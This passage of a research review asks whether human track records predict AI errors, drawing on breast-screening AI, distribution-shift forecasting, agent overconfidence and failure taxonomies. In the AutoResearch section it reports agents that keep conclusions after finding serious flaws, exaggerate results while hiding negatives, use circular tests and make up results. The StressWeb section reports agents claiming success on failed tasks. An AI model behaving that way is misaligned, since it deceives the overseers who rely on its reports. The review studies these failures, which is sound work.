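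Some of these shared misses weren't mistakes, because the cancer didn't show on the scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at scans from 119 Swiss women who later had interval cancers and saw nothing abnormal in 82 cases (69%). If the cancer had also been invisible in 133 of the 145 shared misses in Korea (92%), the remaining errors would have overlapped no more than expected by chance. That share seems too high, so some of the overlap probably comes from cancers that were visible but hard to spot.

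The screening study had only three shared misses, compared with about one expected by chance, which is too few to say much.

None of this shows whether AI differs from a radiologist more than two radiologists differ from each other. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) roughly compares them using Google's system and 723 cancers from two London centres. Both readers missed 44% of the cancers when both were human, and 35% when one was the AI.

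This fits the view that AI's failures differ from people's, but there are other explanations. The pair that included the AI also raised more false alarms (11.8% of women without cancer, compared with 8.7%), and flagging more scans catches more cancers. Human readers may also agree partly because the second reader can see the first one's decision, as in four of the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied.

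The AI was also sometimes right by luck. It flagged 27% of the scans that preceded interval cancers but marked the correct spot in only 16%. This helps to explain why the pairs of readers who made the final decisions overruled 93 of the AI's correct recalls. Of the 84 overruled recalls where the cancer's location was known, the AI had marked only the wrong places in 36. After these decisions, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it. The AI's own record of early catches was therefore a poor predictor of the whole team's results.

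False alarms overlapped less than the Korean misses did. The AI and the radiologists raised them at almost the same rate (9.7% and 9.5%), but 77% of the AI's false alarms were on scans that the radiologists had read correctly. They still shared more false alarms than the about 30 expected by chance. Similarly, results in RSNA's *AI catches one third of interval breast cancers* imply that an AI flagged 27% of the scans on which radiologists had raised a false alarm, compared with 14% of those they had correctly cleared.

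The AI and the radiologists also tended to raise false alarms about different women. The women only the radiologists flagged were 52 years old on average, and those only the AI flagged were 60. Dense breast tissue was a third less common in the AI's group, according to Hall (2025) in *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives with AI*. A clinic that used its radiologists' record to choose which AI results to double-check would focus too much on younger women with dense breasts.

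### First scans, breast density and tumour type

Radiologists recall many more women after a first scan because they have no earlier images for comparison. British standards allow a referral rate 2.3 times as high for first scans. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the first reader recalled 11.8% of women on their first scan and about 4.5% of the others. Google's AI recalled 7.1% and about 6.4%. It doesn't use earlier images, so lacking them doesn't affect it. Anyone who used the ratio between radiologists' recall rates to predict the AI's false alarms on first scans would have badly overestimated them.

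Breast density seems to matter less when comparing missed cancers. MASAI's gain in sensitivity was similar at all densities, and Kelly and colleagues found no notable difference between the AI and the first reader at any density.

The type of tumour affects how serious a miss is, and studies disagree about which types AI misses. Oberije, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, studied 2,011 British cancers. The invasive cancers found by AI and by the first human reader were similar in grade, size and spread to the lymph nodes. The first reader found 86% of the non-invasive cancers, and AI found 77%. Several of the researchers worked for the company that made the software.

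In Denmark, the software did better than the first radiologist on the lowest-grade invasive cancers (71% versus 65%) but worse on cancers without oestrogen receptors (36% versus 46%), which are often aggressive. Google's system, by contrast, did better than the first reader on higher-risk cancers (55% versus 44%). *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found that the cancers AI missed were smaller than those people missed (median 9 mm versus 21 mm), but the study had only 26 cases.

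Some of these differences will be due to chance, because the researchers compared many subgroups. Others are probably specific to the product tested. To predict which cancers an AI system will miss, a hospital would therefore need results from the system it plans to buy.

Even those results might not predict what happens when radiologists use the software. MASAI used the same version as the Danish study, yet its AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 versus 59). This difference could also be chance, but radiologists in MASAI still read every scan and could catch cancers that the software scored too low.

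### Choosing the threshold

The software gives each scan a score, and people choose the threshold at which a scan counts as suspicious. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, combined studies of Transpara, the software used in MASAI. With a threshold of 3 on its ten-point scale, 10,000 scans would produce about 7,180 false alarms and 2 missed cancers. Raising the threshold to 9 would change those figures to about 1,080 false alarms and 12 missed cancers. These are rough averages because the studies differed in quality and software version, but the threshold clearly has a large effect on the error rate.

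A screening programme can choose the software's threshold so that one of its error rates matches the radiologists' record. When Elhakim and colleagues set the threshold at 9.57, the software matched the first radiologist's sensitivity but recalled 4.0% of women instead of 2.7%. At 9.71 it matched the radiologist's specificity but found 104 fewer cancers. In each case, the researchers had to run the software on real scans to learn the other error rate.

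They also chose both thresholds using the same scans they reported results on, so the match might not hold elsewhere. Kelly and colleagues set thresholds using older scans and then ran Google's system silently at two London services. It would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the team changed the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The rate at the second service was still more than twice the human rate.

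Recall rates quickly show when a threshold recalls too many women, but missed cancers can take years to appear. A programme could therefore take much longer to correct a threshold that misses too many cancers, and its software may have changed by then. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian scans. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had caught and the newer one to 93.5%, but both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers.

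## Whether predictions hold when conditions change

Any record describes the conditions in which people collected it. If those conditions change, the error rates in the record, whether for people or for an AI system, may no longer apply. The failure of Google's screening thresholds at two London services is an example.

### Three ways conditions can change

Distribution shift takes three main forms, and all of them can happen at a refund desk.

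The inputs change when the desk receives a different mix of requests but the right answer to each request stays the same. Suppose the agent fails on 12% of requests without a receipt and 1% of those with one. If requests without receipts rise from 10% to 40% of the total in December, the agent's error rate rises from 2.1% to 5.4%.

The frequency of outcomes can change, as when fraud becomes more common but fraudulent and honest claims each look the same as before. If the agent pays 30% of fraudulent claims and refuses 1% of honest ones, its error rate rises from 1.6% to 3.9% when fraud increases from 2% to 10% of claims.

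When the retailer stops accepting opened headphones, the same return request has a different right answer. If nobody updates the agent's instructions, it will wrongly approve these returns.

A company with a record of errors by type of request can forecast the effect of a new mix of requests or more fraud, as long as it knows the new proportions. It needs the agent's own error rates for each type, because the clerks' rates would only predict how the clerks would do in December. It cannot use any record to forecast the effect of a new policy this way, because nobody has decided a case under that policy yet.

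### Predicting accuracy without checking answers

After conditions change, the company could have staff check a sample of the agent's new decisions. That can be slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict accuracy using only old cases with known answers and new cases whose answers are unknown. They developed the best-known methods on image classifiers in 2021 and 2022.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on the same images and tested each on both familiar and new images. They plotted one accuracy against the other on a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For satellite photos from later years, the line explained 98% of the variation between models. Most models did worse on new images, by an amount that could be predicted from their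 accuracy on familiar ones.

To draw that line, researchers need the right answers for the new images. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. They measured how often each pair of models gave the same answer, which doesn't require knowing whether the answer is right. When agreement on new images followed a straight line against agreement on old ones, accuracy followed nearly the same line. The method therefore has three steps:

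1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the old images and on the new ones.
2. Fit a line through these points on the probit scale.
3. Put a model's known accuracy on the old images into the equation of the line to predict its accuracy on the new ones.

For a re-collected set of small photos, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A model with 95% accuracy on the original photos has a probit value of 1.645, so its predicted probit value on the new photos is 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, or 88.6% accuracy. The line fitted to the models' actual accuracies gives 87.9%. The method also includes a check, since the prediction is unreliable if the agreement points don't fall close to a line.

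*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to predict a model's error rate under new conditions using only that model and its confidence scores. Suppose the refund agent failed on 5% of last spring's requests, and 5% of its confidence scores were below 0.62. If 12% of its scores in December are below 0.62, the method predicts an error rate of 12%. The low scores don't have to belong to the requests that the agent got wrong, because the method only matches the totals. It fails when a change makes the agent wrong more often but leaves it just as confident.

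### Where these methods break

The three methods did worst on some of the changes that matter most in practice. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for tumours in tissue slides, which the hospitals stained and photographed differently. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, to 95% accurate on slides from a new hospital. Baek and colleagues found that their own predictions for the same slides were off by 5.5 percentage points on average, and those from thresholded confidence by 11.9.

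In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten prediction methods on 29 sets of new data, using 1,444 models. They scored each method on how well it ranked the models by accuracy, from −1 for an exactly reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. The table shows five of the sets and counts a method as successful if it scored above 0.7.

| New images | Thresholded confidence | Agreement on the line | Successful methods (of 10) |
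|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos with artificial distortions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Everyday objects against new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Wildlife photos from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that the methods still work on new backgrounds because the relation between image and answer stays much the same. New backgrounds can alter a photo a lot, so the size of the change doesn't explain these results. The methods work poorly when a model has learned a shortcut that fails for one group. For example, models trained mostly on blond women and dark-haired men often classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence.

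*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that models that do better on familiar data can even do worse on new data when some training answers are wrong and the inputs contain irrelevant details. A refund agent trained on clerks' past decisions would learn from data with both problems.

### Why every method needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can predict an arbitrary classifier's accuracy after every kind of change. The old cases and the new inputs are compatible with many different sets of right answers for those new inputs, so a forecaster has to assume something about what changed.

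Suppose the agent refuses every damage claim that comes with a screenshot and pays every claim with an original photo. In 1,000 past claims, 80 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 90 of the 900 honest ones had screenshots, so the agent wrongly refused 90 claims and wrongly paid 20, a total of 110 errors. This month, 450 of 1,000 claims have screenshots, and three explanations fit that number equally well.

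| What changed | Fraudulent claims among the 450 screenshots | Agent's errors |
|---|---|---|
| More screenshots, each as likely to be fraudulent as before | 212 | 251 |
| More fraud, with both kinds of claim looking the same as before | 400 | 150 |
| A new app saves honest customers' photos as screenshots | 80 | 390 |

The agent's confidence might be the same in all three cases, but staff could usually tell the explanations apart by investigating 50 randomly chosen screenshots. They could expect to find about 24 fraudulent ones in the first case, 44 in the second and 9 in the third.

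A long human record can help here even if it contains nothing about the agent's errors. The second explanation requires half of all claims to be fraudulent. If fraud has never exceeded 12% in the clerks' twenty years, the company can be fairly sure that explanation is wrong. The record doesn't show which of the other two is right, because nobody had a reason to count screenshots.

Sometimes the model's input doesn't reveal the important change. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that existing methods adjust only for changes a language model can detect in its input, so estimates of its accuracy can be misleading. For instance, a clerk may have heard on the news that a brand of headphones is overheating, while the agent receives only an unusual number of ordinary-looking returns.

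### Language models and agents

Some older methods carry over to language models. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that agreement and accuracy followed closely matching lines for models trained to answer questions, even when they started from different base models.

Forecasting which answers are wrong is harder. One approach trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. In *U-Space* (2026), such probes' scores for telling correct answers from wrong ones fell by 0.10 to 0.22 on new benchmarks, to between 0.60 and 0.69. A simpler probe lost only 0.01 to 0.04, so a forecaster who picks the probe that scores best on familiar questions may get poor predictions on new ones.

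*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested forecasts on two models that wrote programs and then judged whether those programs were correct. No method reliably predicted which judgments to trust after a move from programming puzzles to practical tasks, or the reverse. Forecasts of whether the program was correct held up better, largely because they identified problems on which the model tended to fail. They were much less useful for choosing between several attempts at the same problem. These results are mildly encouraging for the use of human track records, because difficulty seems to be one of the more durable signals, but human records help only where the same problems are difficult for both people and models.

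Calibration can also hold under some changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates confidence from the agreement between a model's answers. When the researchers calibrated this method on mathematics questions in some languages and tested it in others, its calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own probabilities.

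Replacing an agent's model is a change in conditions. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, studied a program that uses a coding agent's first steps to forecast whether it will succeed. When Cao applied the program to agents it hadn't been trained on, its calibration was similar for most of them, but its forecasts of success for GPT-5-mini were about 14 percentage points too confident. This error persisted through repeated checks. On a second benchmark, the program's confidence was never high enough to forecast success for that model, so the error may be specific to the first set of tasks. A company that changes its agent's model would need to check the forecasts again, even if they had worked for several other models.

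Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of changed conditions for agents in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They gave seven models command-line tasks, then changed something a successful attempt had relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. The instructions and grading stayed the same, and the tasks were still possible.

| Model | Success before the change | Success after |
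|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original tasks doesn't reliably predict success after a change. Their figures support a weaker claim. The correlation between success rates before and after the change is about 0.92, so the better agents mostly stayed better. But a straight line fitted to the seven results overestimates GPT-5.4-mini's success after the change by 9 percentage points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 15. With only seven models, the line is also uncertain.

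These drops are probably larger than most real changes would cause, because the researchers deliberately changed the tasks so that strategies that had worked would fail. They also kept a changed task only if GPT-5.5 had solved it at least once, which favours that model.

Strong and weak agents differed more in whether they revised their strategy than in whether they noticed the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was different in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 78% and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. When the instructions disclosed the change, agents recovered 72% of the lost success on average. So if a company knows it has moved a folder or replaced a tool, telling the agent should prevent many of the failures.

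### People and models under distorted images

Researchers can test whether the same changes are hard for people and AI by distorting images step by step and showing them to both. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) tested people and 31 vision models on images with 14 types of distortion, including blur, noise and low contrast. Both had to sort the images into 16 kinds of object.

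Blur and noise at equal settings don't make images equally hard to recognise, so the researchers rated each distortion by how far it lowered human accuracy. They applied a transformation like the probit to the accuracies, then divided the drop by the normal variation in accuracy on undistorted images. The ratings fell into four groups, from images that people recognised about as well as undistorted ones to images on which they could only guess.

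Models typically beat people on undistorted or barely distorted images. As distortions increased, human accuracy was steadier across distortion types, while models did well on some and badly on others. One person's mistakes predicted another person's better than they predicted almost any model's. This was true even for mild distortions, where people still recognised most of the images.

The strength of the distortion also affected how closely a model's errors resembled people's. Convolutional networks, an older design that builds up an image from small patches, made more human-like errors than vision transformers under mild distortion but less human-like errors under strong distortion. With heavy blur or noise, error consistency between these networks and people was close to zero. An overseer who found that human and AI errors matched well on clear images couldn't assume that they would also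 match on poor ones.

The study is a limited guide to current agents because only four people saw each level of distortion, the task was simple, and the models are much weaker than today's best systems. None of the 31 models matched people nearly as closely as people matched each other. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like, so newer systems might do better.

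### Two surprises in hospitals

Doctors have long recorded the symptoms, treatment and death rates of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a US supplier of hospital software, sold a model that warned staff which patients were likely to develop it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured its discrimination at 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

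Some of the gap may come from differences in how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis. But hospitals hadn't learned from decades of data on the disease how well this model would detect it in their own patients. The clinical record later helped the researchers determine which patients had had sepsis.

The London test of Google's screening system is a more recent case. As in the earlier case, the human record helped to reveal the failure but hadn't predicted it. This time it revealed the problem much sooner, because the team was comparing the system's recall rates with the radiologists' before any patient's care depended on the system.

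### Which changes a human record can identify

Some changes make a task harder for almost anyone, such as a rise in fraud, a new policy, a flooded road or an economic downturn. A long human record shows roughly how often these happen and how much damage they do. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), agents ran a simulated business for 132 months, and conditions worsened around months 40 to 60. The human baseline built up more than $150 million in cash in the first 20 months. Most agents stayed near their initial $15 million, and most of their failures came when conditions worsened. Human experience was enough to identify the danger, but not to predict that agents would fail to prepare for it.

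Other changes hardly affect people but can still make an AI system fail. Because people cope with them, nobody records them as causes of error, so the human record doesn't help predict these failures. For example, a programmer who finds that a folder is read-only will usually fix the permissions and carry on, and a clerk may not notice that customers' photos now arrive as screenshots. The effects also differ between AI systems, as the uneven results across distortions and agents show.

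The retailer can therefore use its clerks' record to choose which changes in season, policy and fraud to test the agent on before it encounters them. It will have to run its own trials of changes in file formats, photo quality and software to find out which ones make the agent get refunds wrong.

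## Whether agents fail more predictably on familiar tasks than on novel ones

If a long human record makes an agent's failures easier to predict, the retailer's agent should fail more predictably on refunds than on disputes with customers' AI shopping agents. No published study appears to have tested this with tasks that differ only in the length of their human record. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of ordinary benchmarks and from experiments that change a familiar task so that the usual answer is wrong.

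### Airline requests and open-ended questions

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. In 26 checked tasks at a simulated airline desk, agents changed bookings, cancelled flights and issued refunds under written rules. In 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, agents answered questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. The researchers ran each task five times, and after every run the agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100.

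Over those two years, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Discrimination, a model's ability to distinguish its successes from its failures, generally improved in newer models on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones. Calibration improved on both.

Agents' confidence scores were less reliable on the familiar airline task than on GAIA, although these trends seem to favour the familiar task. Every model was severely overconfident at the airline desk. For most models, having a supervisor take over the tasks with the lowest confidence scores would have worked no better than picking tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. On GAIA, agents were noticeably better calibrated, and most could identify their likely failures at least modestly well.

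The airline results are noisy because 26 tasks yield few failures. If an agent solves 21 of them and fails 5, a discrimination score of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.14, so the true value could be anywhere from chance to very good. Running each task five times reduces this error much less than testing five times as many tasks would.

Other results do suggest that agents are more predictable at the airline desk. The researchers measure an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was generally higher at the airline desk, though still low for a system that handles money. Most of the leading models also did well when the researchers reworded airline requests with typos and abbreviations, while several did much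 worse on reworded GAIA questions. An airline request allows only a few valid actions, but an agent that slightly misreads an open-ended question may start a completely different search.

The kind of failure was also fairly predictable. Among the rule violations the researchers checked for at the airline desk, wrong charges and refunds were the most common for all the models. Anyone who had read a refund desk's error log would have expected wrong amounts to be among the most common errors.

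Rabanser and colleagues warn that difficulty and the way they ran the tests, besides the airline desk's clearer structure, could have contributed to the faster progress there. GAIA isn't very novel either, since looking things up is ordinary office work and people answer more than 90% of the questions correctly. The comparison is therefore mainly between structured and open-ended tasks, and it can't isolate the effect of a human record.

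### Agents' forecasts of their own failures

Programming has one of the best human track records of any task, yet models forecast their own success at it poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. All were overconfident, though more capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident.

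Agents can greatly overestimate how often they will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. An agent that gave a 77% chance of success every time would have a Brier score of 0.47, compared with 0.17 for a constant forecast of 22%. Forecasts made before the work began tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews afterwards, even though the agent knew less. The difference wasn't always significant, but it suggests that Rabanser and colleagues, who asked agents only afterwards, may have underestimated how well agents can foresee their own failures.

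Training can improve these forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), small models in a simulated household learned to predict success from the first steps of a task. The best version's discrimination between tasks rose from 0.825 to 0.897. The models had learned more about which tasks were hard for them, but training did not detectably improve their ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same stage of the same task.

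A human record may improve such forecasts by providing instructions for the task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents were overconfident on average on long, specialised tasks. More reasoning had almost no effect on their overconfidence, but more information about the task reduced it, most sharply at the level of detail the researchers call a protocol. A refund desk with twenty years of history probably has a written procedure to give its agent, while a team that handles a new kind of dispute probably does not.

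That advantage may not hold when the agent's surroundings change. *StressWeb* (2026) found that web agents became more overconfident when researchers disturbed the sites they were using. The effect was worst when the changes affected meaning, and agents then reported success on tasks they had failed.

### How many kinds of failure there are

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether a supervisor who can't tell which refunds will fail can still prepare for the usual kinds of failure. The researchers turned 14 benchmark tasks into 347 test environments and ran 22 combinations of a model and the software that controls it. An AI analyst explained each failure, and an automated method grouped failures with the same cause. It sorted one set of 961 failures into 505 groups, the largest with only 11 failures.

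Most of these failures happened on familiar work. In a breakdown covering 16 of the combinations, about a third came from a single banking-support task and another third from repairs to two data pipelines. Most of the rest came from two GAIA questions. A long human track record evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will fail in only a few ways.

The number of ways depends heavily on how finely one sorts the failures, however. The table shows three ways of sorting the same 961.

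| Method | Groups | Failures in the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 505 | 11 |
| Without the rule that keeps each group's members similar | 23 | 650 |
| Fixed categories | 8 | 264 |

The largest fixed category is incomplete work. It includes cases where agents planned an action without taking it or kept researching until time ran out. A developer needs to distinguish these causes to fix them, but a supervisor can catch many of them with one check for missing output and so doesn't need a separate check for each of the 505 causes.

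Huang and colleagues also tested whether an explanation of one failure predicts others. They built new tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed the setting, then ran the same agent on them. Of 94 explanations tested on at least three new tasks, 48 described failures that never recurred, and only 20 described failures that recurred on two-thirds or more of the tasks. Some explanations may have been wrong, and 6 of 20 sampled test environments had a wrong answer key or an ambiguous output format. Even so, a supervisor who reads about one odd refund shouldn't assume that the stated cause will produce the next one.

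The kinds of failure can be very predictable even when agents research unsolved problems. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight systems 100 research tasks based on published papers. For most tasks, the agents saw what scientists already knew and what remained unexplained, but not the method or the result. Experts read full records of the agents' work and defined 45 patterns of failure. An AI judge then looked for these patterns in all 800 runs and found about 16 per run.

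The most common pattern, in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. This was among the ten most common patterns for seven of the eight systems. Four others were in the top ten for all eight:

- exaggerating results while hiding negative ones
- drawing conclusions that the method didn't support
- measuring something other than what the task required
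- relying on shortcuts or circular tests to confirm a result

Someone who had studied seven of these systems could have predicted many of the eighth's failures. But some failures depended on the system. For example, made-up results appeared in 3 of 100 runs for two of the systems and in 36 of 100 for another.

The two studies classified failures too differently to show whether research failures are more predictable than banking failures. Fei and colleagues used broad patterns and could assign many of them to one run, while the ProbeAgent method put each failure in one narrow group. Even a single scheme gives unstable results if its categories are too fine. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two AI judges classifying agents' mistakes agreed fairly well on ten broad families (kappa 0.66) but poorly on the exact type (0.30).

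Rahman and colleagues also found a large difference between two familiar kinds of work. After a first mistake, agents that repaired software still solved 72% of their tasks, while agents that worked in a computer terminal solved 19%. The software agents were worse at noticing their own mistakes, but failing tests and error messages revealed many of those mistakes. Researchers who compared software repair with a novel task that lacked this feedback could easily mistake the effect of the feedback for an effect of the human track record.

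### When the usual answer is wrong

AI models can fail on a familiar task when someone changes one detail. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the ending so that he leaves on Monday and no trick is needed. They tested nine models and 100 people on 30 such pairs. Models solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, solving 80.5% of them compared with 50.5% of the originals.

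Human results would therefore have predicted the opposite pattern of failures, but the models' failures still had a clear pattern. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, models answered as if there were a trick when there was none. To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. Familiarity made these failures more common, and anyone who knew what a model had memorised could partly forecast them. The models answered with their reasoning modes off, so current systems may do better in ordinary use.

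*Inverse IFEval* (2025) describes a similar mistake, in which a model that has practised many puzzles about how many of each animal live on a farm may start calculating when asked only how many kinds there are. A refund agent could do the same with a request that resembles thousands of others but differs in one detail that changes the answer.

Studies disagree about which changes to a familiar task make models fail. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models were almost perfect on most classic probability puzzles but did over 20% worse on average when new wording disguised them. In *Beyond Memorization* (2026), which used puzzles about what people can infer from each other's knowledge, most models coped well with a new story, but their accuracy fell sharply and varied more from puzzle to puzzle when the logic changed. A supervisor who had seen a model solve every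 standard puzzle would have struggled to predict which altered ones it would fail.

Scores on familiar tasks can also hide differences between agents. Sharma (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six coding agents in four obscure languages and found that agents with similar scores on mainstream benchmarks performed very differently. In two of the languages, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly, which turned part of an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. Advice based on this strategy didn't noticeably help the weaker agents.

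Customer service also changes when a company rewrites its rules. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) simulated support desks whose policies changed over six stages. Across 15,571 conversations, most failures occurred while the agent was handling the customer, even when it already had the rule it needed. Gaps in the written policy and customers who corrected themselves caused severe failures in every model. An experienced clerk would have recognised both as sources of trouble, so the company could have used a human record to choose which conversations to test.

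### Problems that look easy

Models' ratings of how hard a task looks are easy to collect but predict their failures poorly, even on exam questions. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and gave them to 38 models, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average. In separate conversations, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it.

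| Model's rating of the original problem | Correct without the passage | Correct with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% |
| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% |

The models' difficulty ratings identified the hardest problems but were otherwise barely related to accuracy. The correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185. Because many ratings were tied, the group rated hardest contains 17% of the combinations of model and problem rather than a full quarter. A supervisor who checked only that group would catch about 27% of the failures on the original problems, compared with 17% for a random check of the same size.

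The irrelevant passage reduced accuracy most on problems that the models had rated easy. This is partly because models never solved 42% of the problems in the hardest group even without the passage, so accuracy on those problems couldn't fall. Akimitsu also found that reasoning models lost about as much accuracy as others. Models without a reasoning mode repeated the same wrong answer more consistently, so asking them again would be less likely to expose the error.

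### Which way the confounds push

Most of the remaining differences between familiar and novel tasks would make failures on the familiar ones look more predictable, even if the human track record had no effect.

| Difference | Which task it makes look more predictable |
|---|---|
| More training text and clearer rules for familiar tasks | Familiar |
| Better answer keys for familiar tasks | Familiar |
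| Greater skill at familiar tasks, when comparing raw Brier scores | Familiar |
| Shorter familiar tasks | Familiar |
| Faster feedback on familiar tasks | Familiar |
| A wider range of difficulty in one test | The one with the wider range |
| A simulated customer who behaves differently each time | The one without the customer |
| Tests built only from tasks that agents fail | Either, but often neither |

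Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks but used all 165 GAIA questions, so differences in answer-key quality should have favoured the airline tasks. Even so, agents' confidence was more informative on GAIA.

The range of difficulty might explain this. GAIA's questions run from simple lookups to long chains of research. Suppose an agent solves 95% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, and its confidence depends only on whether a question is easy or hard. On an equal mixture of the two, its discrimination would be 0.88. On easy questions alone it would be 0.5, no better than chance, even though the agent's ability to judge its own limits had not changed. The 26 airline tasks may have been too similar in difficulty for confidence to separate successes from failures.

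Devanathan and colleagues' design could help remove several of these confounds. After each policy change, their tickets fall under unchanged, changed or new rules, while the desk, the simulated customers and the automatic grading stay much the same. A retailer could use the same design with its real policies, and compare forecasts of the agent's failures on refunds that clerks have handled for years with forecasts of its failures on refunds under a rule introduced that week. The retailer would have to match the two groups of refunds for difficulty and write both sets of rules equally clearly.

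## Whether overseers catch more failures on familiar tasks

A supervisor who knows refunds well might catch more of the agent's failures on them, even if those failures are no easier to predict than failures on novel disputes. To catch a failure, the supervisor has to predict where the agent will fail, in order to choose which refunds to check, and then notice the error, which can be hard even when the error was easy to predict.

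### Learning where an AI fails

People can learn an AI's error pattern from experience if the pattern is simple. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which players inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for getting the answer without Marvin, so accepting paid only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The players couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they had to learn when Marvin failed.

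If Marvin failed only on small circles, for example, and failed on all of them, players gradually learned to override it on those. They did worse when the errors followed two rules instead of one, or when the objects had more features. They hardly improved when Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others. The payoffs may explain part of this, because accepting advice on the others earned only 1 cent on average, so players lost little by refusing it.

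Language models make less regular errors, and people often have to guess from a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 of these guesses. People estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers trained a small model to imitate the revisions and compared its predictions with the real answers of eight language models. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched expectations best when wrong answers and missed opportunities counted equally, but worst when wrong answers counted 99 times as much.

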